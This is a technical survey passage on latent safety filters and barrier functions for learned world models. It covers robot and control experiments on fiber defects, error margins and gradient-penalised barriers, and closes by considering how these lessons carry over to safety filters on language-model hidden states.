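Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give a severe example of this problem with a cart that balances a pole. The cart must stay within two metres of the centre of its track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position, so the latent model can predict z perfectly even though z omits the position that the safety constraint depends on.

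In two simulated runs, the pole starts in the same position. The first cart starts at rest in the centre, and the second starts 1.5 metres away, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states z and inputs u are identical throughout, yet the second cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the first leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds. Between those times, the first system is safe and the second is not, but no function of z and u can distinguish them. Checking the world model's predictions doesn't help, because the prediction error is zero in both runs.

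A fiber is the set of states that an encoder maps to one latent state z. A safety guarantee may still be possible when a fiber contains both safe and unsafe states. If the quantity that the encoder hides affects how z moves, a filter with memory may be able to estimate it. If the hidden quantity is bounded, or the barrier function h stops falling as that quantity grows, the designer can assume the worst case. No guarantee is possible when the hidden quantity never affects z, grows without bound and keeps lowering h. For linear systems, the designer can usually check for this before training by finding the growing modes that never affect z and testing whether h depends on them.

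### Two margins for a latent certificate

Let φ(z) be a barrier function on the latent state z, and let h(x) measure the true safety of the physical state x. A certificate for φ also applies to h if the designer accounts for two errors.

One is the error of the latent dynamics, which Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, analysed. Suppose the real velocity of z differs from the predicted one by at most e, and φ changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the filter enforces φ̇ ≥ −αφ on the model, with α constant, then in reality

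φ̇ ≥ −αφ − Le.

At φ = −Le/α the right side is zero, so φ can't fall any further. The filter therefore needs a margin of Le/α.

In the example, one car must stay at least 4.5 units from another. The latent state contains the cars' relative position, L is 1, α is 2, and a disturbance can change the relative velocity by up to 1. The margin is therefore 0.5, so the filter is set to keep the cars at least 5 units apart. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other car.

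That margin is enough here because the latent state determines the distance between the cars. In general, the theorem requires every certified latent state to correspond only to safe physical states. Mootz and colleagues replace this requirement with a second margin, the fiber defect. For each latent state z, choose a reference state x_z on its fiber. The defect is

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x that share z.

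Let D be the largest defect over all reachable latent states, and suppose φ(z) never exceeds h(x_z). Then

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D ≥ φ(z) − D ≥ −(Le/α + D).

This lower limit is negative, so it doesn't guarantee safety. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the filter has to enforce the condition on φ − (Le/α + D) instead of φ, and the designer has to check again that inputs satisfying the new condition exist.

A two-variable example from the paper shows the defect at work. Let

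ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = x₁ − ax₂, h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The encoder keeps only z = x₁, and the latent barrier is φ = 1 − z. Suppose z = 0.5, u = 0, and x₂ starts at or below 0.8. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the defect relative to x₂ = 0 is 0.4 and h is at least 0.1. With a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and h falls to −0.5. With a negative a, x₂ can grow without limit. In all three cases, the latent model ż = u is exact and the latent barrier stays at 0.5.

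Neither theorem covers random dynamics, and noise makes the defect harder to bound. If Brownian noise acts on x₂, then x₂ can reach any value with positive probability, so the defect is infinite even when a is positive. A designer could instead choose a limit that x₂ stays within throughout the horizon with probability at least 1 − ε, and add ε to the exit probability, as one does for errors in an estimated state.

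*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adjusts for model error while the robot runs. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, forms a set of plausible states whose size depends on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value in the set. This helps when the world model overestimates the safety of an unsafe action, but it would not help in the example above, where the prediction error is always zero.

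An encoder with a lower prediction error can even have a larger defect. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two. They trained half of them with an added penalty that made the cart's position recoverable from z. These encoders had a higher average estimated latent-model error than the others (1.29 compared with 0.96) but a lower median estimated defect (0.03 compared with 0.80).

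With α = 4, the two margins left a region to certify for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra penalty, but for none of the 29 plain encoders that kept the cart on the track. The remaining plain encoder let the cart reach the end of the track while its latent barrier was still at 0.26. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the penalty still had a region to certify, because Le/α is four times as large. The certification figures are estimates from samples, and the encoders received the true physical state, which an image-based world model does not have.

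### Measuring the problem from labelled data

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a formula for h, but a robot's logs usually contain only images, actions and labels for whether each action ended safely. If these labels are used as h, the defect jumps to its maximum as soon as one fiber contains both safe and unsafe outcomes, so it can't rank encoders. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure based on counting.

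In a continuous latent space, two recorded transitions almost never have exactly the same z and u. The method therefore groups the latent states into clusters and the actions into bins, and each pair of cluster and bin is a cell. The overlap is the fraction of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe transition. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded unsafe transition, including all the safe transitions in that cell. It doesn't need to refuse any other cell, so the minimum is achievable.

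Suppose three cells contain 60 safe and 0 unsafe transitions, 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and 10 safe and 9 unsafe. The filter can accept only the first cell, so it refuses 40 of the 100 safe transitions. It refuses 30 of those because of the single unsafe transition in the second cell. If the filter could accept cells in which up to one transition in ten is unsafe, it would refuse only the last cell, and with it 10 safe transitions. A few wrong labels can therefore raise the overlap considerably.

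The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, so the overlap is only useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

### Where to use the safety labels

The same paper compares three ways of building a latent filter for a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block appears at a random place in the maze, visible in the camera images but absent from the measurements of the ball's position and velocity. Each action consists of five pushes, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

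One design trains a classifier on the latent state that the planner already uses. Another adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. Conformal calibration set each threshold so that the filter would accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The study also included 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

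| Result | Planner's latent state | Labels added to the world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
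| Runs ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, but 37 per cent of runs ended at a wall and 11 per cent at the block. The separate encoder thus removed most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached, although it allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters.

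The planner's encoder receives images of the block, but its output contains little information about it. The filter that uses this output still meets the 2 per cent target because the target is an average over all hazards, most of which involve walls. However, it accepts 15 per cent of the unsafe actions that are dangerous only because of the block. A filter can therefore meet its calibrated failure rate while missing many of the rarer hazards.

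The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the labels enter, because the encoders differ in other ways. The separate encoder is a convolutional network with 20 outputs that also learned to predict how long the ball takes to brake, while the other two are transformers with 192 outputs. The researchers trained the separate encoder three times and each of the others once. The classifier also affects the results. When it received the full physical state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. The scene pairs give the most direct evidence that the other two encoders lost information about the block.

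An additional network on top of the planner's latent state can amplify a weak signal but can't recover one that the encoder removed. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user specify a failure with an image and measure how similar the current latent state is to it. The world model's raw latent states were often not informative enough for this, so they trained a projector to bring out the features related to failure.

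### When the sensors miss the hazard

Sometimes a learned representation lacks information because the encoder never received it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports tests of two such cases on a robot arm.

In one task, the robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. An ordinary camera reveals little about temperature, so the latent state does not show how close the wax is to overheating. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only the ordinary camera, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added.

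To detect such a gap before deployment, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. The estimate was 22 per cent for the ordinary camera and 80 per cent for infrared. Classification accuracy differed much less, at 87 and 97 per cent, partly because a classifier can score well by calling nearly everything safe. The estimate is a lower bound from a linear classifier, so a low value might also mean that the information is present in a form this classifier can't use.

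In the other task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full, which the researchers call a prediction gap. The camera-only model gave a failure probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials.

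Each gap has a partial remedy. For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, and the robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. But the camera image contained no more information about temperature than before, and the robot lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary. The model apparently learned from the extra training that lifting the pan helps, but not when to lift it.

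For the rice, they used conformal calibration with a target of 12 per cent for missed spills. With a full bottle, both models spilled in 14 per cent of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the model with touch allowed 60 per cent of pours and the camera-only model allowed 18 per cent. The camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so it kept spills to 14 per cent by refusing most harmless pours.

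### Barriers with a useful slope

Even if the latent state contains the right information, a classifier may be a poor barrier. The latent filters described so far mostly switch abruptly between the robot's own policy and a safety policy. A CBF filter would make the smallest sufficient correction, but it needs a function that falls gradually as the robot approaches danger.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* why the usual training doesn't produce such a function. The classifier ℓ is trained only to be sufficiently positive on safe examples and sufficiently negative on failures, so it isn't rewarded for giving different values to safe states near failure and safe states far from it. Because ℓ also has to be bounded, it tends to stay near its maximum over most of the safe region and then drop suddenly, and V inherits this shape.

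Suppose a CBF filter requires the next V to be at least 0.95 times its current value. If V falls steadily from 1 by 0.1 per step, the filter intervenes at the first step, because 0.9 is below 0.95. If V stays at 1 until the last moment, the filter passes every action until then and has to make a large correction in a single step.

The paper also proves a bound on how steep V can be. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the steepest slopes of ℓ and V. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step under the same action can increase the distance between two states. The learned V uses a discount factor γ just below 1, which gives less weight to the distant future. If γL_f < 1, then

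L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max(1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)).

To see why, compare V at two states. Their difference is limited either by the slope of ℓ alone, which gives L_ℓ, or by a mixture of the slope of ℓ now and the slope of V one step later, which gives

L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f·L_V.

Solving for L_V gives the second term in the bound.

With the γ = 0.995 used in the robot experiments, the condition requires L_f to be below about 1.005, and contact between a gripper and an object can easily separate similar states faster than that. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in latent spaces. They also conclude that a smooth V requires a smooth ℓ, but an upper bound shows only that a smooth ℓ is sufficient. The practical case for smoothing ℓ therefore depends on the experiments.

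Another problem comes from the training data. In high-dimensional latent spaces, reinforcement learning trains a network Q(z, u) to estimate the value of V after action u. The usual method collects data from the safety policy, which might never grasp the bag. The filter then uses Q to evaluate actions from the robot's own policy, but the training data rarely includes those actions.

The proposed method, LatentCBF, changes both the training loss and the training data. To control the slope of ℓ, it adds a loss term that pushes ℓ up on safe examples and down on failures, and a gradient penalty that keeps the slope close to a small target on straight lines between the two groups. It keeps the original requirement that ℓ have the right sign and needs no new labels. To address the data mismatch, it uses the robot's own policy for half of the simulated training runs. At run time, the filter samples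 thousands of actions, discards those that fail the CBF condition and picks the one closest to the original action from the rest. If none passes, it uses the safety policy.

In a simulated driving task, the gradient penalty reduced the largest one-step change in ℓ from 1.2 to 0.17. The paper reports that, with the penalty, the CBF filter's corrections were 45 per cent smaller than those of a switching filter with the same V, up from 13 per cent without it. Much of that increase arose because the penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. The CBF filter's average correction fell only from 1.3 to 1.1.

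The results on a real robot arm are stronger. The arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, and each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Method | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF filter without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

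The two other filters prevented spills mostly by stopping the robot from lifting the bag. LatentCBF moved the robot to a safer grasp, which raised safe task success from 38 to 80 per cent. Most of the gain came from the starting position where the unfiltered robot always spilled and LatentCBF always succeeded. In the position where the robot's policy varied between safe and unsafe grasps, LatentCBF succeeded in 40 per cent of trials. In a separate test with a fixed lifting motion, the filter trained without mixing the data spilled in 20 per cent of trials, which supports mixing. Because LatentCBF relies on learned networks throughout, it has no formal guarantee.

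### What carries over to language models

The experiments on the two margins, the overlap, missing sensor data and LatentCBF all used robots or simulated control tasks, so we can only infer their lessons for language models. However, researchers have directly tested whether different texts produce the same hidden state in a language model.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The states are analytic functions of the model's weights, so two given prompts can share a state only for a set of weights with probability zero, and ordinary training does not move the weights into that set. Billions of comparisons on six models produced no matches. The proof does not cover rounding the weights or activations to a few bits, which can still make different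 prompts share a state.

Exact loss of the prompt is therefore not the main problem in language models, but different states can still be too similar for a filter to separate. In the maze, the planner's latent states for the two scenes in a pair also differed slightly, typically by about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes, but the classifier could not use the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from its hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until one matches, a search that a barrier network does not perform. Measuring the overlap on a language model's hidden states would show how well they separate harmful from harmless text at a given resolution.

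A filter can also use a smaller state than the model's own. For example, the state in Hu and colleagues' dialogue barrier leaves out the model's answers. This is an exact case of the fiber problem, and better training of the barrier alone can't fix it.

Some information is missing from the text itself. The same question about a drug's lethal dose may come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning, just as the same image may show a full or an empty bottle. *BarrierSteer* has a further problem because it labels whole responses, and the early states of a response don't determine how it will end. If two sampled responses to one prompt begin with the same words and only one becomes harmful, their identical early states receive opposite labels. The barrier can at best learn how often such an opening leads to harm.

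Applying the two margins would require numbers that are hard to obtain for a language model. BarrierSteer does not bound the error of its assumed dynamics. Computing the fiber defect requires a numerical measure of how safe a text really is, which the available classifiers only estimate.

Flat or steep barriers are probably a problem here too. BarrierSteer's training does not control the slopes of its barriers, and the dialogue barrier's sensitivity to a tiny change in its threshold may be a related symptom. LatentCBF's gradient penalty needs only examples labeled safe or unsafe, so one could add it to BarrierSteer's training without new labels.
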